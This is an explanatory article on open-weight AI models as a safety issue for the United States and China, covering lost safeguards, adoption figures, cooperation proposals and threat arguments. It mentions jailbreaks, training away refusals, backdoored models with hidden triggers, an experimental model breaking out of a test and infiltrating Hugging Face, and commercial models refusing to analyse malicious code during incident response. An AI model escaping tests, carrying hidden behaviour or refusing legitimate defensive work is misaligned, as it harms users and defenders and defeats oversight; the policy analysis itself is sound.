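# Open-weight AI models as a safety concern shared by rival AI powers

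## What open-weight models are and who publishes them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Companies in the United States, China and France publish such models free of charge, and developers around the world use them in products and research. Once other people have copies, neither the company that trained the model nor its government can recall them. The United States and China, which are rivals in AI and the two largest sources of these models, therefore have to deal with the effects of each other's releases as well as their own. People disagree about whether the two countries should do this jointly, separately or hardly at all, and much of the disagreement depends on how the models work and who uses them.

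### What a download allows

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mostly of numbers. During training, the developer feeds it very large amounts of text and adjusts the numbers until the model predicts that text well. Later rounds of training teach it to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. The resulting numbers are called weights. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes them as the parameters that determine a model's output for a given input. Small models have around a billion weights and can run on a phone, while the largest have more than a trillion and need powerful computers.

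Unlike a customer of an online service, a person who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, without the developer seeing the questions or answers. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to change what it does, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. They can then share the result as a derivative model, within the terms of the licence. Those terms have become more permissive. Alibaba limited some sizes of its 2024 model Qwen2.5 to research use, but its Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1, both from 2025, have standard software licences that permit almost any use, alteration and redistribution. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) uses a sample of American and Chinese models from a public leaderboard, of which 189 are official releases and 1,792 are derivatives that other people made from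 them.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", though companies and newspapers often treat the two as synonyms. The standard definition of open-source AI also requires the code and a description of the training data detailed enough for an outsider to understand how the model was made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases and lists none that meets the data requirement. The American research institute Ai2 (2026), however, publishes its training data along with its weights. The difference matters a good deal to scientists who want to reproduce or audit a model's training, but much less for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and retrain it.

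### The controls a developer gives up

A closed model stays on the developer's servers. Customers use it through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model. Because every request passes through the developer's machines, the developer can apply safeguards against harmful use at several points. Publishing a model's weights removes most of these safeguards.

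| Control | In a closed service | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Access checks | The developer can verify identity, refuse customers or countries, and reserve risky functions for vetted users | Gone; anyone with the file is a user, and only the licence terms remain |
| Filters | Separate programs screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones | Gone on private copies, unless the person running the model installs their own |
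| Monitoring and account bans | The developer can look for patterns of abuse and shut out the people responsible | Gone; the developer sees nothing of private use and has no accounts to close |
| Withdrawal and repair | The developer can switch a model off or correct a flaw for all users at once | Gone for existing copies; the developer can publish a better version, but nobody has to adopt it |
| Trained-in refusals | The model declines some requests, and customers cannot reach the weights to change that | Still in the file, where anyone can try to train them away |

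Researchers use the term tamper resistance for the degree to which trained-in refusals survive such attempts.

Publishing a model's weights limits a government's ability to restrict access to it. In the summer of 2026, a short-lived ban cut off overseas access to Fable 5, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, as *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) mentions in passing. Such a ban can work because the weights sit on servers that one company controls. A similar ban on an open-weight model could not cut off access for people who had already downloaded it.

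Developers can still supervise some users after publishing a model's weights. Many people use open-weight models through the developer's own app or API, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, and the developer keeps its filters and logs there. It loses this oversight when people run private copies, which a person with something to hide would choose to do. For this reason, some developers and researchers favour staged release, in which vetted testers get access first, a hosted service follows, and the weights come last, if at all.

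Arguments over whether to publish also use three other terms. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. A model that repeats a chemistry textbook adds little, while one that can find software flaws that no earlier open-weight model could find may add a lot. Frontier lag is the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones, which Mozilla estimates at a little over four months. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. DeepSeek openly used answers from its own R1 model to train smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. A separate dispute concerns the accusation that Chinese firms distil closed American models without permission.

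### The publishers

More than a dozen Chinese organisations publish capable models. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, concentrates on one large flagship at a time, as does Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM series. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, instead publishes a range of sizes in its Qwen family, from models small enough to run on a phone to very large ones. Other publishers include Tencent, with its Hy models, and the electronics maker Xiaomi, with MiMo.

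In the United States, Meta became known in this field for its Llama models, Google publishes the Gemma models, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, publishes Nemotron. OpenAI released two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 nearly six years earlier. Amazon had released its first open-weight model by early December 2026, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. Apart from Nvidia, these companies have mostly offered open models alongside stronger closed ones or, in Meta's case, moved between open and closed models. In France, Mistral's early models led the field for a time after ChatGPT appeared.

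An open model published in one country can be an adaptation of a model from another. Hugging Face, a New York company that runs the main website for sharing open models, publishes periodic surveys of what developers share. Citing the summer 2026 survey, the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 reports in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of the year were adaptations of Chinese ones. Some had been fine-tuned, and others had been converted to a new file format or for a particular chip. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, were among the few originals. A policy that classified models by the publisher's country would therefore count many adapted Chinese models as American.

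### How many people use them

Nobody knows how many people run open-weight models, because private use leaves no central record. Researchers rely on indirect measures, each with its own bias.

Downloads are the most common measure of adoption. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 mainstream language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026 and counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, 723 million of American models and 163 million of European models. The Chinese total passed the American total in the summer of 2025. Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, about twice Llama's 476 million.

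In this count, a download is any request to the server for a model's files. Automated tests that fetch the same small model every night add a download each time, while a company that fetches a model once and serves a million customers from its own copy adds only one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) uses internal records that exclude the duplicates, which gives a stricter measure. Each country's share also depends heavily on which developers are included in the total. Meinhardt and colleagues give Chinese developers 17.1 percent of all Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers 15.8 percent. Hugging Face (2026) later put the Chinese share over the past year at 41 percent, but it also noted that individuals and groups with no clear home country account for about half of all downloads on the site.

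Company figures require even more caution. Rai reports that Alibaba said its models passed 3 billion downloads "in the past six months", against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, gives the same 3 billion as a cumulative total. Either version is hard to reconcile with the 942 million that Lambert and Brand found for Qwen up to March. Alibaba leads on every measure of downloads, but this comparison probably overstates its lead, because the Google and Meta figures come from Hugging Face alone, while Alibaba probably counts other channels too.

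Download totals are least useful for judging danger, because the large models that worry safety researchers most account for few downloads. In Hugging Face's summer survey, as reported by 华尔街见闻, models under a billion parameters make up 83 percent of downloads among models of known size, and those over 100 billion make up 1 percent.

Counts of derivatives come closer to showing which models developers build on. Lambert and Brand count a model as a derivative if its maker names a parent model and it has more than five downloads, and they exclude mere repackaging. By February 2026, 70 percent of new derivatives had a Chinese parent, up from 10 percent in November 2023. Hugging Face's summer survey counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, as quoted by Constellation Research. The autumn edition, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), raised that to more than 170,000, according to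 a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI*, 2026). Alibaba claims over 300,000. In South Korea, a think tank found that 49.3 percent of the 1,845 models local accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026 had Chinese parents, up from 1.2 percent in 2023.

Government-backed AI projects in Japan and Singapore have built on Chinese open-weight models. In March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as the country's largest model, partly funded by Geniac, a government programme. Its configuration files revealed that Rakuten had started from DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. The Japanese laboratory Abeja, also funded by Geniac, built on Qwen, and Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen for its flagship model, Sea-Lion. *Exporting Ideologies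 via AI?*, a study of the Japanese market, found that some Chinese models still gave answers in line with Chinese political orthodoxy after Japanese companies had retrained them.

Another measure is how much text models process for users, counted in tokens (words or parts of words). UA.News reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, models from Chinese laboratories processed 73 percent of tokens and those from American laboratories 19 percent in the latest week on record as of 3 December 2026. OpenRouter carries both open and closed models, and its customers are developers, many of whom are sensitive to price. But American models lead among the general public, with 81 percent of AI app downloads in the third quarter of 2026, according to an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

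Scientific papers provide a cleaner test because researchers report which model they used. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million articles and separated papers that used a language model from those that only mentioned one. In the first half of 2026, 44.0 percent of papers that used a single model family used an open-weight one, including 22.0 percent that used Qwen. Of the papers that compared several families, most of which were studies of AI itself, 87.2 percent included at least one open-weight family.

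The growth is uneven, however. After adjustment for other factors, Chinese open-weight models appeared in 37.1 percent of papers that used a single model family and had a link to a Chinese institution, and in 9.2 percent of those with no visible link to China. Dunivin concludes that scientists are following a shift in the market more than a commitment to open science. That seems right, though open weights also let researchers archive a model and run the identical version years later, which a closed service cannot guarantee.

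### Why companies give the weights away

Training a large model is expensive, and the leading American laboratories recover the cost by selling access. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best weights proprietary, and their income depends on doing so, as Takshashila's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) explains. Companies that publish their weights need another source of revenue.

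Alibaba benefits through its cloud business, since a firm that builds on Qwen is a likely customer for the servers and software Alibaba sells around it. Singapore's choice of Qwen may draw others in Southeast Asia the same way. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud of their own and work with clients on whatever machines the clients have. According to one report from March 2025, at least 72 local government agencies in China were using adapted DeepSeek models. Nvidia and the rival chipmaker AMD publish models tuned to their own hardware, so each model helps advertise their chips. Reputation is another motive, since researchers want their work read and reused, and so is pressure from competitors. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of closed models, published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 in June 2025.

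American chip controls give Chinese firms an extra reason to publish their models' weights. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chinese developers responded in part with designs that need less computing. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion parameters but activates only 32 billion of them for each token. Publishing the weights also helps with the chip shortage, because users abroad can run the models on their own chips. A company can then win users worldwide even if its own data centres could never serve them all. According to Homeland Security Newswire, open weights have also so far allowed Chinese models to be distributed abroad without an export licence.

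The Chinese government has encouraged open-weight development, at home as industrial policy and abroad as a contrast with American restrictions. Meinhardt and colleagues find that it did so mostly by creating favourable conditions. They find little sign of direct subsidies for open-weight work, and conclude that DeepSeek rose with limited state support, if any. The White House called open-weight models a strategic asset in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, a month before OpenAI released gpt-oss.

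Wei Sun, an analyst at the research firm Counterpoint, told CNBC that open models may steer work towards a company's cloud or hardware but that lasting revenue remains uncertain. Without that revenue, some of today's publishers may stop releasing the weights of their best models, and forecasts that assume a steady supply of free weights would need revising.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3

The main releases came within eighteen months.

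- **20 January 2025:** DeepSeek published R1, which works through problems step by step before it answers. Investors had not expected such a model from a Chinese start-up, and Nvidia soon suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history.
- **29 April 2025:** Alibaba released Qwen3 in eight sizes.
- **July 2025:** Moonshot released Kimi K2 on the 11th and Z.ai released GLM-4.5 on the 28th.
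- **August 2025:** OpenAI published the two gpt-oss models.
- **February 2026:** Alibaba released Qwen3.5.
- **July 2026:** Moonshot launched Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on the 16th by the account of the investor Tunguz. The full system followed on the 27th, according to the Xinhua report in Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

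Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) calls it the largest open model in the world.

Each of these releases helped its publisher compete. A developer in Jakarta or Chicago who adopts Kimi K3 relies less on American services, which extends the reach of both Moonshot and China. But the models put people in both countries at risk. A fraud ring anywhere can download K3, try to train away its refusals and run it where Moonshot can't monitor it, targeting Chinese victims as easily as American ones. The same is true of gpt-oss and Nemotron. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* observes that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Beijing let Moonshot release K3, so its officials evidently found the risk acceptable. Neither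 the American nor the Chinese government had a part in releasing the other country's models.

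## The case for joint oversight by the United States and China

Some researchers think that open-weight models are the best place for the United States and China to begin cooperating on AI safety. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on safeguards, made this case in June 2026 in the online magazine The Wire China. They think open weights suit two governments that distrust each other, because both countries have similar interests in them and either can examine the other's models. The evidence for some of the argument's four premises is much better than for others.

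### Why begin with open weights

People in any country can misuse an open-weight model, whoever published it, and blocking a website does little to prevent this. Loke and Casper point out that Chinese companies supply a large share of the models downloaded from Hugging Face, even though China blocks the site. The damage from misuse can also spread across borders. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) cite two scholars who compare the global effects of a cyberattack shutting down much of Chinese manufacturing to those of the COVID pandemic.

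Americans have reason to care how well Chinese developers protect their models, because open-weight models cross borders. Knight and Singer (2026), in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, cite US government tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Standard jailbreaks drew harmful answers 94 percent of the time from one version of DeepSeek's R1 and 8 percent of the time from comparable American models. The spread of open-weight models is easy to confirm, but how much harm it causes depends on marginal risk, which is much harder to measure.

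Loke and Casper also argue that both governments want open-weight models to flourish and therefore both fear an accident that would discredit them. They call such an accident a "Chernobyl moment", after the 1986 Soviet reactor disaster, which damaged support for nuclear power in the West as well. *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025) makes a similar point about AI in general. Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, expects that a major failure would bring sweeping restrictions and duplicate testing requirements in other countries, which would slow both powers.

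Official statements support the first half of this premise. The White House endorsed open models in its 2025 action plan, and in July 2026 Chinese President Xi Jinping urged a Shanghai audience to encourage open source, as The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports. But each government mainly wants its own country's models to flourish. In August 2026 CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* described a reported White House proposal to ban Chinese open-weight models outright. After a disaster involving a Chinese model, American officials might well blame China and promote American models instead. The two governments share the fear only if they expect the public to blame open models in general, whichever country they come from.

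Beijing may become more selective in its support for open-weight models. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, China may introduce tiered rules to balance the models' benefits against their security risks. That would strengthen Loke and Casper's case, because Chinese regulators would have to decide which open models are dangerous enough for stricter treatment, a problem American officials also face.

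The most distinctive part of the argument is that outsiders can test open models independently. An American laboratory can test the Chinese developer Moonshot's published models without asking the company for access or relying on its account of the results. With a closed model, an outside tester depends on the developer to supply the right version. Both countries already examine open models. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested DeepSeek's, and Loke and Casper say that a think tank linked to the Chinese government evaluated 15 Chinese open coding models for misuse and other risks. Testers therefore have access, but their tests may not find the dangers that matter, and outsiders can begin this testing only after the weights are public.

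During Xi's 2015 state visit, the two governments promised not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. A standard for published weights could avoid that problem if it dealt only with what a model does when run, which both governments could test because they would have access to the weights.

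Finally, Loke and Casper warn that rules made separately will become harder to align. The two countries' rules already differ. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 created voluntary testing for high-risk models before release, while China has mandatory registration and testing. The warning is a forecast, and Knight and Singer describe a case that is partial evidence against it. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, revealed that he had secretly altered the genes of twin babies. China then outlawed unauthorised editing of inheritable genes in human embryos, and many of its biosafety ethics rules now match those of Europe and North America, at least on paper. Rules can therefore be aligned late, but in gene editing this took a scandal of the kind that Loke and Casper want to prevent.

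### From a working group to shared standards

Loke and Casper propose a working group rather than a treaty. Policy and technical experts from both countries, informed by each country's leading developers, would meet regularly to compare concerns and methods. If the group succeeded, it could lead to shared standards for high-risk open-weight models and give the two sides a place to clear up misunderstandings. Later, the two countries might also agree on red lines, or limits on dangerous abilities, for closed models. Loke and Casper do not specify which models would count as high-risk or what would happen to a developer that ignored the standards.

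Such a group would need to survive bad periods in the wider relationship. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, draw on earlier arrangements such as the two countries' military talks on safety at sea. They conclude that dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see value in attending. A group on open-weight models would have a narrower scope than one on AI as a whole.

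The two governments have since taken up part of the idea. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected talks with China to cover "both open and closed weight models", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. In November he described a dialogue in which the two sides could exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports. This resembles the working group's exchange of methods but does not include shared standards.

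Other supporters of cooperation would be content to stop there. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, recommends "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other does, and they would exchange methods along the way. He thinks it matters far more that both get better at building AI safely than that both do the same things. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also want the two countries to exchange technical practices without bargaining. They would postpone any red lines or release restrictions until the two sides had built some trust.

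### What to discuss and what to leave out

Chinese scholars have published their own agendas. One of the broadest is by Xiao Qian of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) also calls for a joint technical working group, along with designated contact points for AI emergencies.

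| Proposal | Risks to discuss | Matters to leave out or postpone |
|---|---|---|
| Loke and Casper | Misuse of open-weight models, including in biology and cyberattacks | Geopolitical point-scoring; red lines come later |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; errors that could cripple critical infrastructure | Chip export controls, Chinese access to US models, and pressure on China to publish less |
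| Castro | Weapons design and automated cyberattacks; joint tracking of incidents | Harmonised laws; domestic harms such as biased algorithms and unsafe cars |
| Knight and Singer | Pathogens, cyberattacks and deepfakes, with a focus on how to test and build safeguards | Specific attack methods, sensitive biology, and techniques that expose a model's inner workings |
| Xiao | Misuse by terrorists and criminals, malfunctions, and effects on children, jobs and education | Few topics, but no new sanctions just before talks |

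All five proposals include cyberattacks and biological misuse. They differ more over social harms. Castro would leave political deepfakes and privacy to each country, because the damage is mostly domestic. Xiao wants joint responses to deepfakes and AI-enabled fraud, and suggests that the two countries may find it easiest to show goodwill on child protection and employment. But agreement on those subjects would do little about dangerous open-weight models. After the May 2026 summit, the newsletter AI Safety in China summarised the views of a Tsinghua scholar who favoured focusing on narrow areas of clearly shared risk and called a sweeping framework "unrealistic".

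Knight and Singer's limits on what the two countries should discuss suit closed models better than open ones. Knight and Singer would include filters and usage restrictions, which operate outside the model, and exclude methods that require access to its inner workings. Castro suggests joint research on how to stop people from modifying models to bypass safeguards, which is more useful for open models because filters do not constrain people who run their own copies. MacCarthy and Schonander also want collaboration on the security of open models, which they call an unsolved technical problem. Once a model's weights are public, there is less reason to keep its inner workings secret, although the developer's training methods may still be secret.

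Joint technical work could, however, help a rival build stronger AI. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes several ways this might happen. Tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also be used to train models to do so. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of chips. Better safety may also encourage riskier use. During the Cold War the United States shared with the Soviet Union devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear launches. American officials withheld them from Pakistan, partly for fear that Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness.

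RAND therefore considers non-technical subjects, such as incident reporting and risk management, safer to discuss. It notes that all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting, so American officials could learn from Chinese practice. Knight and Singer think technical talks can go further if each side explains how it organises a test without revealing the prompts or biological knowledge used in it. Sheehan would weigh how much each technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. For example, he would share a method that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary. The principle is sensible, but Sheehan does not explain how officials would estimate those percentages before sharing the method.

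Chinese and American experts could compare test results more easily on an open-weight model, since both sides already have it. They would still need to protect the most sensitive test questions, but a working group that exchanged only general procedures might find it hard to explain why two laboratories had reached different results.

### Safety standards as trade weapons

Loke and Casper acknowledge that either government may be tempted to use safety standards against the other's companies. The United States could set a standard that Chinese models fail and then press other countries to adopt it. In May 2026, Bessent gave Chinese officials some reason to suspect this. He said Washington would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into its approach and take it to the world, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He also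 doubted there would be talks if China were ahead.

American arguments about Chinese models often combine safety with commerce. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* criticizes DeepSeek's weak safeguards in the same passage as it objects to Chinese models displacing American open-source developers. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products, citing data security and supply chain risks. Chinese authorities have made accusations too. According to Xiao, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Any of these security concerns may be genuine, but the companies accused have reason to doubt it.

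One answer is to keep trade out of the safety talks. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, rejects any deal that would ease chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Sheehan agrees, and says the United States should walk away if Chinese officials want only such a deal. MacCarthy and Schonander add that Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese models. The governments have followed at least part of this advice. Their September talks did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

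Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* recommends applying the same tests to every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. When a model's weights are published, Moonshot or a laboratory in Singapore could rerun an American test and expose a rigged result. This protects against false findings, but much less against a biased choice of what to test or where to set the pass mark.

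Even a fair standard would affect the two countries differently. Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their leading models, while the strongest American models are closed. A rule that covered only high-risk open-weight models would fall mainly on Chinese companies, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see pressure for such limits as an attempt to make China less competitive. Loke and Casper would set red lines for open models first and extend them to closed ones later, but Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask for limits on both at once.

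### What each side means by safety

Chinese and American officials may agree on words and still disagree about their meaning. Xi has called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Kimmel notes that such terms can mean protecting users or protecting a country's own technology from foreign threats. Chinese regulators have also long worked on what they call content security, which includes keeping politically sensitive material out of a model's answers. An American developer could not accept a joint safety standard that required this.

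For the first official dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted, according to Singer. He believes the two sides' concerns have since moved closer. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models in seven areas of serious risk and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the laboratory's results resembled his company's. Chinese guidance now also lists models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*.

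Negotiators can reduce the remaining confusion over what each side means by "safe AI" by agreeing on specific tests. Both sides can observe whether a model gives a novice working instructions for a pathogen, even if their definitions differ. The two governments would still have to agree on how much help is too much.

People with experience of these negotiations are less hopeful than the safety researchers. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial safety dialogues to rate twelve possible topics. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic on almost every topic. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, so it is weak evidence for the exact odds. When he combined feasibility with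 importance, however, weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls and misuse by non-state actors ranked near the top, and all three bear directly on what strangers might do with downloaded weights.

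## The case for treating Chinese open models as a threat

Many officials and analysts in Washington regard Chinese open-weight models as a competitive and security problem first and a subject for cooperation second. On 20 November 2026 Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview he praised an agreement with Xi on human involvement in military decisions, so he evidently thinks the United States can negotiate with China and still treat its models as a danger.

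People who see Chinese open models as a threat worry about dependence on China, censorship, data security, cyberattacks and the loss of the American lead. Speeches and articles often combine these worries, but a measure that addresses one may do nothing about another. A bank worried about its customers' data, for example, can run a Chinese model on an American server, but that doesn't stop a criminal from using the same model for cyberattacks.

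### Dependence on Chinese models

*Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, describes how dependence on Chinese open models could grow. Developers adopt a cheap open model and build on it, and their work makes the model more attractive to other developers. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall cites a Mozilla count that put Chinese open-weight models in seven of the top ten places on OpenRouter in August 2026.

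Chinese open models attract customers mostly on price. An analyst at Brookings estimates that Chinese models offer about 90 percent of the capabilities of an American model at a fraction of the cost. When customers switch, American laboratories have less money for research. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Williams (2026) warns that the United States bet on the most advanced models and may be losing ground to cheaper open ones.

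Dependence could also spread to hardware. According to the Hudson Institute, another think tank, China is trying to build the software that connects open models to chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers. A country that adopted the models, software and chips together would buy fewer American chips and AI services.

A company that depends on an open-weight model is in a safer position than one that depends on an online service, because nobody can take its copy away. It needs China only for the next version, and it can switch to another supplier for that, although retraining and testing a replacement takes time.

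Closed American models also carry a risk for foreign customers, who could lose access to them, as the brief ban on overseas access to Anthropic's models showed. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research called the ban "a great move for China", according to Fortune (2026). A hospital in Brazil that needs a model it can count on for five years might reasonably choose a Chinese model it can download over an American one available only by subscription.

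### Censorship and hidden behaviour

Chinese developers must follow Chinese content rules, and the effects of the training they do to comply stay in the weights wherever someone runs them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic says that DeepSeek used its Claude model to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic infers that DeepSeek probably wanted the examples to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects, though it saw only the requests and not what DeepSeek did with the answers.

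The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 policy proposal, says that several Chinese models write less secure code depending on who the user is. Such flaws are harder to spot than an evasive answer about the 1989 Tiananmen protests. They could be deliberate or an accidental effect of political training, but a company that installs the code has the same security hole either way.

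The more extreme fear is that a developer has trained a backdoor into a model, so that it behaves normally until it encounters a particular phrase or situation. Anyone can test published weights for this, but testers may never find the trigger. Users can reduce the danger by checking code the model writes as they would a stranger's, and by retraining the model to answer political questions. Neither precaution is complete. Some Japanese models, for example, kept some Chinese political positions after retraining.

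### Who runs the server

Many Americans worry that Chinese models will send their data to China, but Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, says safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model, Semafor reports. DeepSeek receives questions typed into its own app, but questions sent to a copy of its model on an Amazon or Microsoft server go to Amazon or Microsoft.

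Sacks's reply largely settles the question for a chatbot. An agent needs more care because it can open files and run programs on its own. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, tells Hall that much of the danger lies in the software around a model, which determines what the agent can reach. An agent with hidden instructions and an open internet connection could in principle send files abroad from a server in Virginia. The company running the agent can prevent this by limiting its connections, which is a sensible precaution with an American model too.

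American hosting also prevents a Chinese company from cutting off the service, which removes one form of dependence. It does not fix censorship or insecure code, because the host runs the same weights, and it does not affect attackers or the American lead. The October order to remove DeepSeek products from civilian agencies, which cited data security, therefore makes more sense for the app than for a copy on a government server.

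### Use by attackers

According to *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*, a report in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, Bessent said in his November interview that any AI-based attack seen today originates in Chinese models. His claim is false, because an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and infiltrated Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, as Hall recounts.

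A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Some attackers have used DeepSeek's models, and Chinese companies publish most of the capable open models, some of which are easy to jailbreak. But the lack of monitoring attracts attackers most, and they can run gpt-oss unmonitored too.

Bessent argues that American laboratories should respond by staying ahead and giving the country the means to protect itself. This works only if defenders can use the better models. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, it first tried commercial American models, but their safety restrictions prevented them from analysing some of the malicious code. It then used a Chinese open-weight model.

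### Distillation and the American lead

Distillation weakens American chip controls because a developer short of computing power can learn from a stronger model that someone else has already paid to train. The developer can collect the stronger model's ordinary answers, ask it to write out its reasoning step by step, or have it grade the weaker model's answers so that training can reward the good ones. If the developer then publishes its weights, anyone can download the resulting model.

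American companies have complained about distillation since early 2025, when OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of it. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said they had been targets, according to Lawfare, and Google described one attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Anthropic published the most detail, accusing three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

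| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, according to Anthropic | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading and politically safe answers | Account data led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, and vision | Account data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
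| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools | Account and server data, with timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the companies gained access through resellers that spread requests over thousands of accounts. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Some of Anthropic's industry partners reported seeing the same actors on their own platforms.

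This is fairly strong evidence that the companies collected answers on a large scale and broke Anthropic's terms, though Anthropic competes with them and outsiders can't inspect its logs. It is much weaker evidence of how much the answers improved the Chinese models. DeepSeek, the company that most alarmed Washington, accounts for only about 1 percent of the exchanges.

Anthropic also argues that people wrongly take fast Chinese progress as proof that chip controls have failed, when much of that progress depends on American models. It adds that the controls still help because distillation at scale itself needs advanced chips. This second argument is less convincing than the first, because although training on an American model's answers takes chips in China, the American company's own servers generate those answers.

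#### The government's accusations

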